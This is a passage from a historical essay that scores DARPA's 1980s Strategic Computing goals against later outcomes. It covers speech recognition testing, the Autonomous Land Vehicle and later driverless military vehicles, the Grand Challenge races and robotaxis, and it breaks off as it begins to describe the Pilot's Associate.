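By about 2023, large language models could hold open-ended conversations and answer questions about long documents. If that counts as reaching the goal DARPA set for 1993, it took 40 years instead of ten, a slip ratio of four. But the goal may still not have been met by then, since DARPA wanted a system that commanders could rely on in battle.

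The contrast with speech recognition is large, even though the same planners set both groups of goals in the same document. This may be partly because a correct transcript is easy to define, and engineers could steadily improve accuracy with more recordings and faster computers. Understanding a report requires knowledge of the world that nobody in the 1980s knew how to collect on the necessary scale.

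### What shared tests changed

Newell's study group recommended in 1971 that researchers use public, high-quality data, so that others could understand the basis of any claim. The first program did not fully follow this advice, and the argument over Harpy was one result. From 1984, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the test methods and criteria beforehand.

DARPA and the federal standards agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then held yearly evaluations with common tasks and test materials. DARPA also brought researchers and officials together twice a year to review progress. Groups without DARPA contracts could take part, and AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI did.

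The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, which then moved quickly into products. A shared score made it hard to defend a favorite method that kept scoring poorly. This helped hidden Markov models, which had been far from the mainstream of AI at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. They used statistics about sounds and word sequences instead of rules written by linguists.

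The council notes that the yearly tests may also have narrowed the range of approaches, because a new idea often performs worse than a mature one at first. No one can know which methods researchers abandoned too early, but the concern is reasonable when a laboratory's funding may depend on its next score. Critics also saw the tests as a sign that DARPA was losing interest in basic research.

Dragon Systems, which James and Janet Baker founded in 1982, shows how the research reached users. When the Bakers worked at IBM in the late 1970s, their program had a 1,000-word vocabulary and took about an hour to decode a sentence. Dragon won its first DARPA contract for continuous speech in 1986 and demonstrated a 5,000-word continuous system on a personal computer in 1990. In July 1997 it released NaturallySpeaking, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a competing product a month later,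 and together the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

Most of this use was civilian. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab adopted DARPA-funded technology for a telephone service that recognized the names of 13,000 securities. The military had a narrower success in Bosnia, where DARPA supplied devices that translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian.

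DARPA kept numerical targets and regular tests in its programs of the 2000s, including EARS for transcribing speech and GALE for translating and analyzing foreign-language speech and text. As of 2026, ordinary phones can take dictation from most speakers without limiting them to a fixed vocabulary and can translate between dozens of languages, though noise, strong accents and less common languages still cause more errors.

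## Did the Autonomous Land Vehicle do what was planned?

The Autonomous Land Vehicle, the showpiece of DARPA's Strategic Computing, was supposed to drive itself using a camera and computers, first along roads and later across open country. Unlike speech researchers, who could start with a quiet room and a good microphone, its engineers had to cope with sunlight, shadows and dirt from their first test. The vehicle met most of its early targets between 1985 and 1987, but it was still far from the final goal when DARPA canceled the project in 1988.

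### The goal and the milestones

DARPA's 1983 plan describes an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle that could travel up to 50 km cross-country. It would plan a route from a digital map, avoid obstacles, check its position against landmarks and change its route when necessary. When it arrived, it would identify targets and report what it found. Its navigation and vision systems were to work at speeds up to 60 km/h.

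The plan is unclear about whether the vehicle was to reach 60 km/h on roads, off them or both. The National Research Council's *Historical Perspective*, a short history of robot vehicles, gives dated milestones. On roads, the vehicle was to drive at up to 10 km/h in 1985, start avoiding fixed objects in 1986 and reach 80 km/h by 1990. Off the road, it was to reach 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989, still far below 60 km/h.

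The plan had four separate objectives for the vision software:

- **Fiscal year 1986:** model and recognize simple terrain with crude objects.
- **Fiscal year 1988:** recognize landmarks in simple terrain and match them with a map.
- **Fiscal year 1990:** do the same for landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain.
- **Fiscal year 1992:** carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment.

By October 1985, the driving goals had become easier. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) lists a demonstration for each year up to 1990. The 1990 demonstration included a 50 km drive at up to 50 km/h, but on paved and unpaved roads. The cross-country part was only 20 km, through woods with isolated obstacles.

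### How DARPA chose the numbers

Robert Kahn originally wanted an underwater vehicle, which would have had simple controls and no terrain to deal with. But the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so Kahn reluctantly agreed to a land vehicle for the Army, which made vision the main problem.

DARPA had been funding computer vision research since the 1970s, through a program that was planned for five years but was still running after twenty. Progress was slow. The 1983 plan mentions a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved along a corridor.

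Clinton Kelly, the program manager who led the planning, wanted ambitious milestones that would force vision researchers to make faster progress. He and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly thought their answers were much too cautious. He told Roland and Shiman that he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected strongly, and both sides compromised on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers still found too hard. Ohlander called the program "a real stretch".

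Kelly's increase is too small to explain the later shortfall. If he had raised a speed target from 50 to 60 km/h, for example, the original 50 would still have been far above the 5 km/h that the vehicle could manage off the road. The researchers' own estimates must also have been far too optimistic, at least for the later goals.

### How the vehicle followed a road

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract in August 1984. The contract was worth $10.6 million over 42 months, with an option for $6 million more. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software.

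The vehicle was a fiberglass box on eight wheels, about 3 meters high and more than 4 meters long, with a diesel engine and room for racks of computers. Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987), in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*, describe how the software turned pictures into a three-dimensional description of the road. In the first version, the process had six main steps:

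1. A color video camera took a picture of the road ahead.
2. An image processor combined the red, green and blue parts of the picture to make the road stand out.
3. The software traced the edges of the road and calculated points along its center.
4. It converted these points into positions on the ground in front of the vehicle. The resulting list of positions was called the scene model.
5. A second program compared the scene model with earlier ones. If the new model was implausible or missing, the program could use stored data about the road instead.
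6. The program worked out a path, and the control system steered along it. It used a compass and wheel sensors to correct the vehicle's course.

The vehicle had to keep moving while the computers analyzed the next picture. In late 1985, they took 1.75 seconds to process each one. At 10 km/h, the vehicle traveled almost five meters in that time, so it always steered using slightly outdated information.

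For the second demonstration, Martin Marietta added a laser scanner, which measured the distance to points in front of the vehicle. This helped the software find the road's surface and, later, obstacles. But the image processor was too slow to analyze both kinds of data at once, so the software had to use one or the other.

### The road demonstrations

DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one on the original schedule. The vehicle had to follow a smooth road for 1 km at 5 km/h, using its vision system for at least 75 percent of the way, according to *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, a paper by its engineers (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985).

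In the demonstration, the Autonomous Land Vehicle drove 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds. It was under visual control for 870 meters, or 86 percent of the distance, comfortably above the minimum. Its average speed was about 3.5 km/h, well below the target, though Leighty and Lane reported it as 5 km/h. DARPA still treated the demonstration as a success.

Even so, the vehicle was a large advance. Around 1980, a robot cart at Stanford University took about five hours to travel 30 meters across a room with a few simple objects in it. DARPA said its vehicle was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle.

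The vehicle passed a harder demonstration in November 1985. It had to reach 10 km/h on straight sections, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a junction, turn around and drive back. This time it had to rely on its own sensors all the way.

Lowrie and colleagues listed a 20 km drive at 20 km/h for 1986, on a road with intersections and obstacles. That year the vehicle drove only 4 km at 10 km/h. The June demonstration still went well enough for Kelly to repeat it for the press a few weeks later. Martin Marietta began adding obstacle-avoidance software only after that.

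The vehicle reached 20 km/h in November 1987. Its average speed was 14 km/h, 4 km/h more than DARPA then required, and it steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h. The engineers' schedule had called for roughly this performance a year earlier, in 1986, and over a longer distance.

### Why light and dirt confused it

The software relied heavily on color differences to separate the road from everything else. Engineers had to adjust it by hand for different roads and conditions, and it could behave differently from one test to the next.

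The Autonomous Land Vehicle could usually tell pavement from the dirt beside it, but this was harder when other vehicles had tracked dirt onto the pavement or when the low fall sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface. Tree shadows and fresh patches of asphalt also created edges unrelated to the shape of the road. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had similar trouble with their own robot, whose software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and they had to mark the edges of a park road with masking tape.

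Finding the edges was only half the problem. A picture is flat, so the software also needed some assumption about the shape of the ground to work out how far away each edge was. The team went through four methods:

| Method | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| Vanishing point | Worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself |
| Flat earth | Fast, but not very accurate, and suitable only for level ground |
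| Hill and dale | Handled uneven ground, but not curves |
| Zero bank | Handled curves as well, but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers |

A faster computer would have helped with the last of these, but it would not have produced one method that worked on every road. As late as 1991, Carnegie Mellon's researchers concluded that no single vision system could handle all roads, let alone all outdoor settings.

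Fixing one problem could also cause another. In early 1986, the engineers installed a device that turned the camera when the road curved. The camera and the vehicle both turned to correct for the same bend, so the vehicle overshot, swerved from side to side and ran off the road. The engineers soon fixed the software but had to scrap the device because the heavy camera stripped its gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly.

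### How the demonstrations crowded out research

Under the plan, Martin Marietta would show the vehicle to the public, and university researchers would use it to test new vision software. The best of that software would then go into the next demonstration.

The schedule made the plan hard to carry out from the start. DARPA hired Martin Marietta first and the vision researchers later. Carnegie Mellon got its contract in January 1985 and MIT in August, and three other groups joined in 1986. Martin Marietta therefore had little choice but to buy existing parts for its first demonstrations.

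DARPA then added a yearly technology review to the main demonstrations. To prepare for June 1986, Martin Marietta began trial runs the previous December and carried out more than 400 tests in the last two months. This left little time to try university software that might not work. The researchers could not easily test their software remotely either, because Martin Marietta's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most of the researchers used, and were not connected to DARPA's computer network.

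The deadlines also encouraged narrow solutions. One contractor's method for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a parking lot. Charles Thorpe, who led Carnegie Mellon's work on road following, feared that engineering and demonstrations would displace the program's scientific goals. The emphasis on speed was a particular problem because some of the most useful vision research was easier to do with a vehicle that barely moved.

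Robert Cooper had expected a demanding application to pull research forward. Instead, under what Roland and Shiman call "the tyranny of the demonstration", the company avoided risky new methods because a failure in front of Congress and the press would have been so embarrassing.

The project faced other obstacles besides the pressure. Many academics had little interest in making their software work on someone else's machine, and programs from different laboratories were hard to combine. When DARPA later offered researchers much freer use of the vehicle, few accepted, and most preferred to take recordings from its sensors back to their laboratories.

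Cooperation improved from 1986. Carnegie Mellon supplied software for planning paths, detecting obstacles and processing images, and Martin Marietta enrolled one of its employees in Thorpe's program. By 1987 the vehicle had a parallel computer developed with Strategic Computing money, and engineers could replace parts of its software much more easily.

### Across open country

The most impressive result came in August 1987, when a team from Hughes, another contractor, brought its planning and obstacle-avoidance software to Denver. The vehicle drove cross-country on a route the software had planned from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes. *Historical Perspective* describes this as the first cross-country drive by an autonomous vehicle using its own sensors.

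The Hughes software connected route planning closely to the sensors, so the vehicle could react quickly to obstacles instead of stopping to plan a whole new route. In trials over about a year, the vehicle traveled several kilometers at a time at 3.5 to 5 km/h.

However, the vehicle completed only about 75 percent of its runs, even in favorable conditions. The ground was fairly open and dry, and the tests took place in daylight. The vehicle could reliably detect obstacles only if they were at least 60 to 90 centimeters high, so the team chose routes without smaller ones.

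The laser scanner measured shape but not material, so a dense bush produced a cluster of points much like a rock's, even if the vehicle could have driven through it. Ditches were another major problem. These limits matter a great deal for a military vehicle, which has to operate on whatever terrain the battlefield has.

### Why DARPA canceled it

The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the program. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration, instead of combining the new ones DARPA was paying for.

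Kanade was not a neutral judge, since his university was building a rival vehicle with DARPA's money. But Ohlander had raised much the same worry before the first demonstration, and the company's choice of methods also supports the criticism.

On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test machine for researchers. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. Running the test machine would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year, plus $2 million for related research, and hardly anyone wanted to use it.

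The Army did not step in to save the program. Leighty and Lane had written in 1985 that the Army was very interested in robot vehicles, but both worked for Army laboratories, one of which administered the contract. The Army had also planned its own trials using the program's road-following software. However, its near-term plans relied mostly on remote control, and it had no formal requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer complained that DARPA's vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

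DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. Martin Marietta stopped work that winter.

### Did Navlab make the program worthwhile?

The strongest evidence in the program's favor is the work that continued at Carnegie Mellon. Ohlander had doubted from the start that Martin Marietta would have time for experiments, so he paid the university to develop its own vehicle. In 1985 the university proposed to build two vehicles for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced this to one, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab.

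Navlab carried its computers and the graduate students who programmed them, so the students could fix mistakes on the spot. It had no speed targets, and in early tests it moved at 10 centimeters per second.

The van won because of ALVINN, a neural network that graduate student Dean Pomerleau described in 1988. ALVINN learned to steer from examples of a person driving. It learned which features of the camera image mattered for steering, rather than following rules about what a road looks like. This avoided much of the hand adjustment that had slowed Martin Marietta. By 1991, ALVINN could follow roads at more than 80 km/h.

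One ALVINN network learned to follow a road with tall grass on either side, then had trouble after the grass was cut and turned brown. A later system, RALPH, combined Pomerleau's approach with a more explicit model of the road. In 1995 it steered a car for 98 percent of the way from Washington, D.C., to San Diego, while the two researchers on board worked the accelerator and brake.

The Good Science Project argues in an essay that the Autonomous Land Vehicle may have done more for DARPA's general research than the program's other two applications combined. The vehicle gave vision researchers one of their first real tests outdoors and made the weaknesses of their methods obvious. It also helped justify raising DARPA's vision budget from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million.

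This is a good argument for funding vision research, but a weaker one for the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon already had two small robot vehicles in 1984, and it built Navlab partly because Martin Marietta's machine was so hard to use. The breakthrough came from neural networks, which the planners of Strategic Computing had largely ignored. It fits Cooper's belief in fixed applications less well than Kahn's view that research should be free to follow unexpected discoveries.

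### Scoring the results

The fairest test of the demonstrations is the set of milestones from 1983, since DARPA and Martin Marietta later changed the details.

| Year due | Milestone | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Roads at up to 10 km/h | 10 km/h in November 1985 | Hit |
| 1986 | Avoiding fixed objects on the road | Demonstrated in 1987 | Partial |
| 1987 | Off-road at up to 5 km/h | 3.5–5 km/h on selected routes in 1987 | Hit |
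| 1989 | Off-road at up to 10 km/h | Not reached before cancellation | Missed by this vehicle |
| 1990 | Roads at up to 80 km/h | 20 km/h; ALVINN passed 80 km/h in 1991 | Partial |

The program largely met its milestones up to 1987. The obstacle test was a year late, which gives a slip ratio of 4 ÷ 3, just over the limit of 1.3. Counting the off-road milestone as met is generous because it specified a speed but no success rate.

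As the 1990 milestone shows, speed alone can mean little. ALVINN reached 80 km/h within the 30 percent margin, but it only followed the road. In the late 1980s, a German university's vehicle drove at about 100 km/h on the autobahn with simple software that tracked road edges and markings. The German vehicle did not detect obstacles, and shadows or puddles could confuse it.

Results were worse for the vision objectives. The software partly met the 1986 objective, because it could model simple terrain and find large objects but often could not identify them. The other three objectives count as missed. DARPA canceled the vehicle before the demonstrations that were to include landmarks. In the early 1990s, cross-country vehicles could still detect little more than large, isolated obstacles, and researchers had not yet worked on recognizing militarily useful features such as tree lines.

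The Autonomous Land Vehicle clearly missed its final goal. DARPA had wanted a vehicle that could cross 50 km of country, find targets and report back. When the program ended, the vehicle could cover a few kilometers of carefully chosen ground at walking pace, and it had never carried out a reconnaissance mission. Driverless vehicles did not complete long off-road courses until DARPA's desert races of the 2000s.

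## How late did the promised driverless military vehicles arrive?

Military research on robot vehicles continued after DARPA canceled the Autonomous Land Vehicle in 1988. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a DARPA race. But DARPA's 1983 goal was a scout vehicle that could plan its own cross-country route, identify targets and report back. As of 2026, no army relies on a ground vehicle that does all this by itself.

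### Demo II and Demo III

Beginning in 1992, DARPA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the next major program, Demo II. Its engineers fitted self-driving equipment to Humvees, the Army's light trucks. ALVINN, the neural network from Carnegie Mellon, steered the vehicles on roads. On open ground, the vehicles used stereo vision, which measures distance by comparing the views from two cameras.

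The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives top speeds of 71 km/h on paved roads and 24 km/h on dirt roads. Off the road, the safe speed depended on how far away the cameras could detect an obstacle, and so on the obstacle's size:

| Height of obstacle | Detection distance | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 6 m | 5 km/h |
| 40 cm | 10 m | 13 km/h |
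| 1.5 m | 40 m | 32 km/h |

The 1.5-meter obstacles were fake rocks made of foam, and the course had no smaller obstacles. The highest speed is therefore weak evidence of how the vehicle would have done on unfamiliar ground.

Demo II reached one of the milestones that the Autonomous Land Vehicle had missed, a speed of 10 km/h off-road, which was due by 1989. By 1996 at the latest, a Demo II vehicle had driven at 10.8 km/h over grass, among obstacles at least a meter high. This took up to 13 years instead of the planned 6, a slip ratio of about 2.2. Ditches were still a problem, and the software still treated clumps of grass as solid objects.

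The Army Research Laboratory ran the next program, Demo III, which began under a Pentagon robotics office. Its engineers built small vehicles that combined video, infrared, laser and radar data, aiming for speeds of 32 km/h off-road and 64 km/h on roads. Lacaze, Murphy and DelGiono, who worked on the controller, describe how the vehicles used digital maps and their sensors to plan and replan their own routes. Soldiers tested the vehicles on scouting tasks, which made Demo III closer to the 1983 mission than any of DARPA's later races were.

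The final demonstration took place in Pennsylvania in November 2001. The Army then tested experimental vehicles in deserts and snow in 2002 and 2003. According to *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, a person had to step in about every 2 km, or every 20 minutes. That works out at roughly 6 km/h, which is a little faster than the Autonomous Land Vehicle had managed 15 years earlier but only a quarter of the speed of vehicles with drivers.

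### The deadline from Congress

In 2000, Congress set a goal for unmanned vehicles in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, *Public Law 106–398*. The armed forces were to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that:

- one third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet would be unmanned by 2010
- "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned"

The law counts remote-controlled vehicles as "unmanned", so the armed forces could have met the goal without any AI. But it defines the two fleets narrowly. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft that could get through working air defenses. The ground vehicles were those the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, its plan for a new family of crewed and robotic vehicles.

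| Goal | Fleet at the deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 2010 | 20 B-2s, no F-117s and no unmanned aircraft of the required kind | Miss |
| Ground vehicles, 2015 | No combat vehicles from Future Combat Systems, crewed or unmanned | Miss |

The Pentagon ended DARPA's joint program for unmanned combat aircraft in 2006. The Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008 and lost one of its 21 B-2s in a crash that year.

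A more loosely worded aircraft goal might have been met. In early 2012, the US military had about 7,500 drones and 10,800 piloted aircraft, so drones made up about 41 percent of the total. But most of the drones were small scouts that soldiers launched by hand, and none could do the job of a B-2 bomber.

The ground goal is harder to assess because the fleet it referred to never existed. The Army had planned to buy 675 heavy robots at about $5 million each, some of them armed, and around 1,200 medium ones. The Pentagon canceled the crewed vehicles in the same program in 2009, and the Army later dropped the larger robots too. The goal was also missed across the Army's whole fleet of fighting vehicles, which in 2015 included thousands of tanks and troop carriers but no unmanned combat vehicles in regular service.

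Small robots did much better. By 2009 thousands were in Iraq, mainly to inspect and dispose of bombs, as Laird reports in *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition*. They were useful because they let an operator stand at a safe distance, and they needed little ability to drive themselves. Laird also reports that 93 percent of the money planned for unmanned systems in fiscal year 2010 was for aircraft, so the larger ground vehicles had far less money as well as a harder technical problem.

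These two missed goals count less against DARPA than the others, because Congress chose the fractions and dates. But DARPA used the 2015 goal to justify its next approach, a race with a cash prize.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

By 2002, more than a decade of military funding had produced only "a few slow and clumsy prototypes", according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. To attract new people to the problem, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed a desert course fastest, provided it finished in under ten hours. It barred teams from using federal money to prepare, and 106 applied.

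The first race took place in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), two of the 15 vehicles that qualified withdrew before the start, and four got no farther than the starting area. Another flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and one got stuck on a rock the size of a football. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, driving 7.4 miles of the 142-mile course before it left the track on a mountain bend.

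The Grand Challenge race achieved one of DARPA's written aims, which was to attract new researchers. But it clearly failed to produce the vehicle DARPA had also asked for, one that could cover a militarily useful distance at an average of at least 15–20 mph. Route Fifty's *Grand Challenge Wrapup* (2004) quotes DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, as saying "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", but his claim is only partly fair given that requirement.

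DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005. The results in DARPA (2006), a report to Congress, were very different:

| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 106 | 195 |
| Course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Vehicles selected | 15 | 23 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, of which 4 within ten hours |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes 8 seconds |

Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg converted by a Stanford University team, won with an average speed of 19.1 mph (31 km/h), finishing about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. The result surprised some experienced roboticists, who had expected the challenge to remain unsolved for years, so expert forecasts in this field could be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

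### What changed in 19 months

Most of the vehicles in both races were mechanically capable of driving the course. The main difference was the software, and the winning team had designed Stanley on that assumption. Its method had five main steps:

1. Five laser scanners on the roof measured the shape of the ground ahead. As the car moved, the software combined their measurements into a three-dimensional map.
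2. The software looked for sudden changes in height and marked each small patch of ground as drivable, blocked or unknown. It had to allow for errors in the car's estimated position, because a slight tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. The team tuned this step with data from human driving, in which any ground the driver had crossed counted as drivable.
3. The lasers were reliable only to about 25 meters, which was too short for high speeds. The software therefore noted the color and brightness of the ground that the lasers had found to be drivable, and searched the camera image for similar ground farther away.
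4. If the distant ground looked clear, the car could speed up. Otherwise it slowed down until the lasers could check.
5. The car also slowed down on rough ground, using limits that the team had set by recording how a person drove.

Stanley kept relearning what the road looked like as it drove, so it did not need the hand adjustment that had slowed work on the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Unlike ALVINN, it also combined learning with an accurate laser map.

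Practice also helped. Stanley's complete system was working by December 2004, and the car drove itself many hundreds of miles before the 2005 race. Carnegie Mellon, which had led in 2004, came second and third.

The distances exaggerate the improvement, though. In 2004 the leading vehicles reached steep mountain roads within the first eight miles. In 2005 DARPA started the course on a dry lake bed and left the most dangerous mountain pass until the end, so a vehicle with the same weaknesses could have traveled much farther than in 2004.

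DARPA also gave the teams a lot of help with navigation. Two hours before the start, it gave them the route as a series of closely spaced points, with speed limits between them. The vehicles followed these points by satellite positioning, mostly along dirt roads and trails. DARPA had ranked driving problems by difficulty, and it put unimproved roads with closely spaced points at the easiest level, well below open country with no points.

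DARPA told Congress the finishers had conclusively shown that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. That is true of the best vehicles on this course, but 18 of the 23 did not finish. DARPA acknowledged that operating near people and in cities was still a challenge for the vehicles.

DARPA spent about $7.8 million plus the prize on the second race, less than the first phase of the Autonomous Land Vehicle had cost in 1980s dollars. That spending understates the full cost of developing the winning vehicles, because companies such as Volkswagen and Intel supported the Stanford team, and both leading universities drew on years of earlier research.

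The races were also demonstrations, but they did not affect research in the same way as the demonstrations of the 1980s. Each team controlled its whole vehicle, so its programmers did not have to persuade a contractor to use their software. Teams could also take risks, because DARPA needed only one team to succeed.

### The Urban Challenge

DARPA's third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air force base in California. Each vehicle had to drive about 60 miles in six hours while obeying California traffic rules. It had to merge, park, pass stopped cars and take its turn at junctions, with human drivers and other robots on the same roads.

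Reliable Plant reported 11 finalists, six of which finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the $2 million first prize, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the roads beforehand. But the vehicles had to predict what other drivers would do, which the desert races had hardly tested.

Most of the finishers used a spinning sensor whose 64 lasers measured distances in every direction. Team DAD, a small team from Morgan Hill, California, had tried out the idea in the 2005 race and then sold the sensor to its rivals.

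### RACER and open country

DARPA returned to off-road driving in 2021 with RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). According to SpaceWar, the program's goal was to show that vehicles large enough for combat could drive themselves over complex terrain like that found on real missions. Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote competing software for identical vehicles.

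In March 2023, the teams tested their software at the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert. According to ExecutiveGov, they completed more than 55 runs and covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph. Army Technology reports that each run was about 4 to 11 miles long and that the top speed was 25 mph. For the first time in the program, some vehicles drove with nobody on board, though a safety operator followed in another vehicle. Later that year, DARPA began testing the software on a 12-ton tracked vehicle in Texas.

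RACER's vehicles averaged about half Stanley's speed, but they drove over rougher ground and could not just follow a road, so the two results are not directly comparable. Their average was roughly three times the speed the Autonomous Land Vehicle reached off-road in 1987.

### Military ground robots in 2026

RACER has led to at least one possible transition. Researchers from the University of Washington team founded Overland AI, whose ULTRA vehicle can carry 1,000 pounds at up to 35 mph. In 2025, US Army engineers and paratroopers used two of these vehicles in 15 trial missions (Mackenzie, *Autonomous Tactical Vehicles Deployed for Live Mission Trials*, 2025). That August, the company announced that the Army had chosen it for another project on self-driving vehicles (ASDNews, *Overland AI Selected by US Army*, 2025).

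These were still trials, and the Army has often stopped at this stage. In 2002 the National Research Council doubted that the technology for trucks that follow a lead vehicle would be ready by 2006. Army planners were still preparing to lend soldiers 70 such trucks for a one-year trial in 2019. The Army also spent several years developing a Robotic Combat Vehicle. It halted the program in 2025 and then asked companies about a cheaper design.

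Ukraine has gone further with simpler machines. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, its forces have used thousands of ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines, and have armed some of them. Operators steer most of them by remote control. These robots would count as unmanned under the definition Congress adopted in 2000, but their use does not show that a vehicle can scout by itself.

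### Robotaxis

Driverless vehicles first reached regular use as city taxis. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and soon hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. As of 2026, it carries paying passengers in several American cities.

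Robotaxi service grew out of DARPA's races, although private companies paid for most of the development. It began 13 years after the Urban Challenge, so even the best demonstration was a long way from a working service. It is also only distantly related to what DARPA promised in 1983. A robotaxi drives on roads that its company has mapped in detail, and it can stop and call for help when it can't handle a situation, whereas a military scout may have no road, recent map or radio link.

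### How late is the goal of 1983?

The last dated step toward the 1983 goal, reconnaissance in a changing environment, was due in fiscal year 1992. That gives a planned time of nine years. The slip ratio depends on which later event counts as the vehicle's arrival:

| Event | Year | Slip ratio | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo III | 2001 | 18 ÷ 9 = 2.0 | Speed, and driving for long without human help |
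| Second desert race | 2005 | 22 ÷ 9 = 2.4 | Route planning, open country and reconnaissance |
| RACER's desert trials | 2023 | 40 ÷ 9 = 4.4 | Runs of 50 km, speeds of 60 km/h and reconnaissance |
| Regular military use | Not by 2026 | At least 43 ÷ 9 = 4.8 | Not yet reached |

The 2005 race is the most favorable choice a DARPA supporter could reasonably defend. Stanley drove more than four times the 50 km in the original goal, but DARPA's staff had planned the route and the car only had to look for the way ahead. RACER better matches the cross-country part of the goal, though its runs were much shorter than 50 km.

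All of these ratios are well above 1.3, so the goal counts as late whichever event we choose. Neither Strategic Computing nor its successors produced a vehicle that could do the whole mission, so the goal as worded was missed.

The figure for military use may overstate how far the technology lagged. Small drones can now search for targets over tens of kilometers without crossing ditches or avoiding rocks, and they are much cheaper than a robotic truck. Armies therefore have less need for the ground scout that DARPA planned in 1983, even if engineers could build one.

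## What became of the computer assistant for combat pilots?

The Pilot's Associate was the second of the three military applications in Strategic Computing. DARPA wanted a computer that would help a fighter pilot make decisions but leave the pilot in charge. Lockheed demonstrated much of this in a simulator in 1988 and 1989, but the system never reached an operational cockpit. Newer DARPA software can fly a fighter through a dogfight by itself, but in 1983 the agency promised an assistant for the pilot.

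### What the assistant was meant to do

By the early 1980s, fighter pilots were receiving more information than they could absorb, and their control handles alone had dozens of switches and buttons. DARPA's 1983 plan proposed an assistant that would take over routine work so that the pilot could concentrate on tactics. It was supposed to:

- learn from its own pilot how to respond in particular situations
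- take spoken commands, and reply with speech and pictures
- watch the aircraft's systems for early signs of a fault
- keep track of friendly forces, enemy aircraft and other threats
- revise the mission plan as the situation changed
- share some of what it learned with the assistants in other aircraft

For example, a pilot could tell the assistant in advance how sensitive the controls should be if enemy fire damaged a wing. If that happened, the assistant would make the change without waiting for an order. It would also contain tactics from experienced pilots to help a newcomer on the first day of combat.

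The planners thought that monitoring the basic power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, more than a typical expert system of the time had in total. The computer would also have to process them perhaps 100 times faster than existing machines could.

DARPA planned to try the assistant with combat pilots in simulators, and then in research aircraft. In the final test, pilots would fly on instrumented combat ranges with and without the assistant, and evaluators would compare how well they fought. This test was better than most in the plan because a system that passed every technical demonstration could still fail it by distracting the pilot.

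### An enthusiastic customer

The Air Force wanted the Pilot's Associate from the start, whereas the Army had shown little interest in the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The Air Force laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, did most of the planning and supervised the work. A panel of experienced flight crews and engineers advised the project, and the vice commander of the Tactical Air Command supported it.

Roland and Shiman quote an Air Force scientist who called the statement of work an "almost philosophical document". It had no detailed performance requirements, so the government could change direction as the research progressed. This gave the contractors useful freedom but made success harder to define.

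The Air Force and DARPA chose two teams in February 1986. Lockheed received $13.2 million to lead a team of companies and universities working on combat between aircraft. McDonnell Aircraft received $8.8 million for a system to help pilots attack targets on the ground. Both companies paid half the cost of the work because they hoped it would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. In April 1991 the Air Force chose the Lockheed design that became the F-22, which removed this incentive just as the project was running into trouble.

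Boeing also built an early version. Payne (1988) describes four prototype expert systems that Boeing tested on their own and then connected to a flight simulator.

### How five expert systems shared the work

Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe the finished design. Sheila Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the project, and Carl Lizza was its program manager. The design had five parts:

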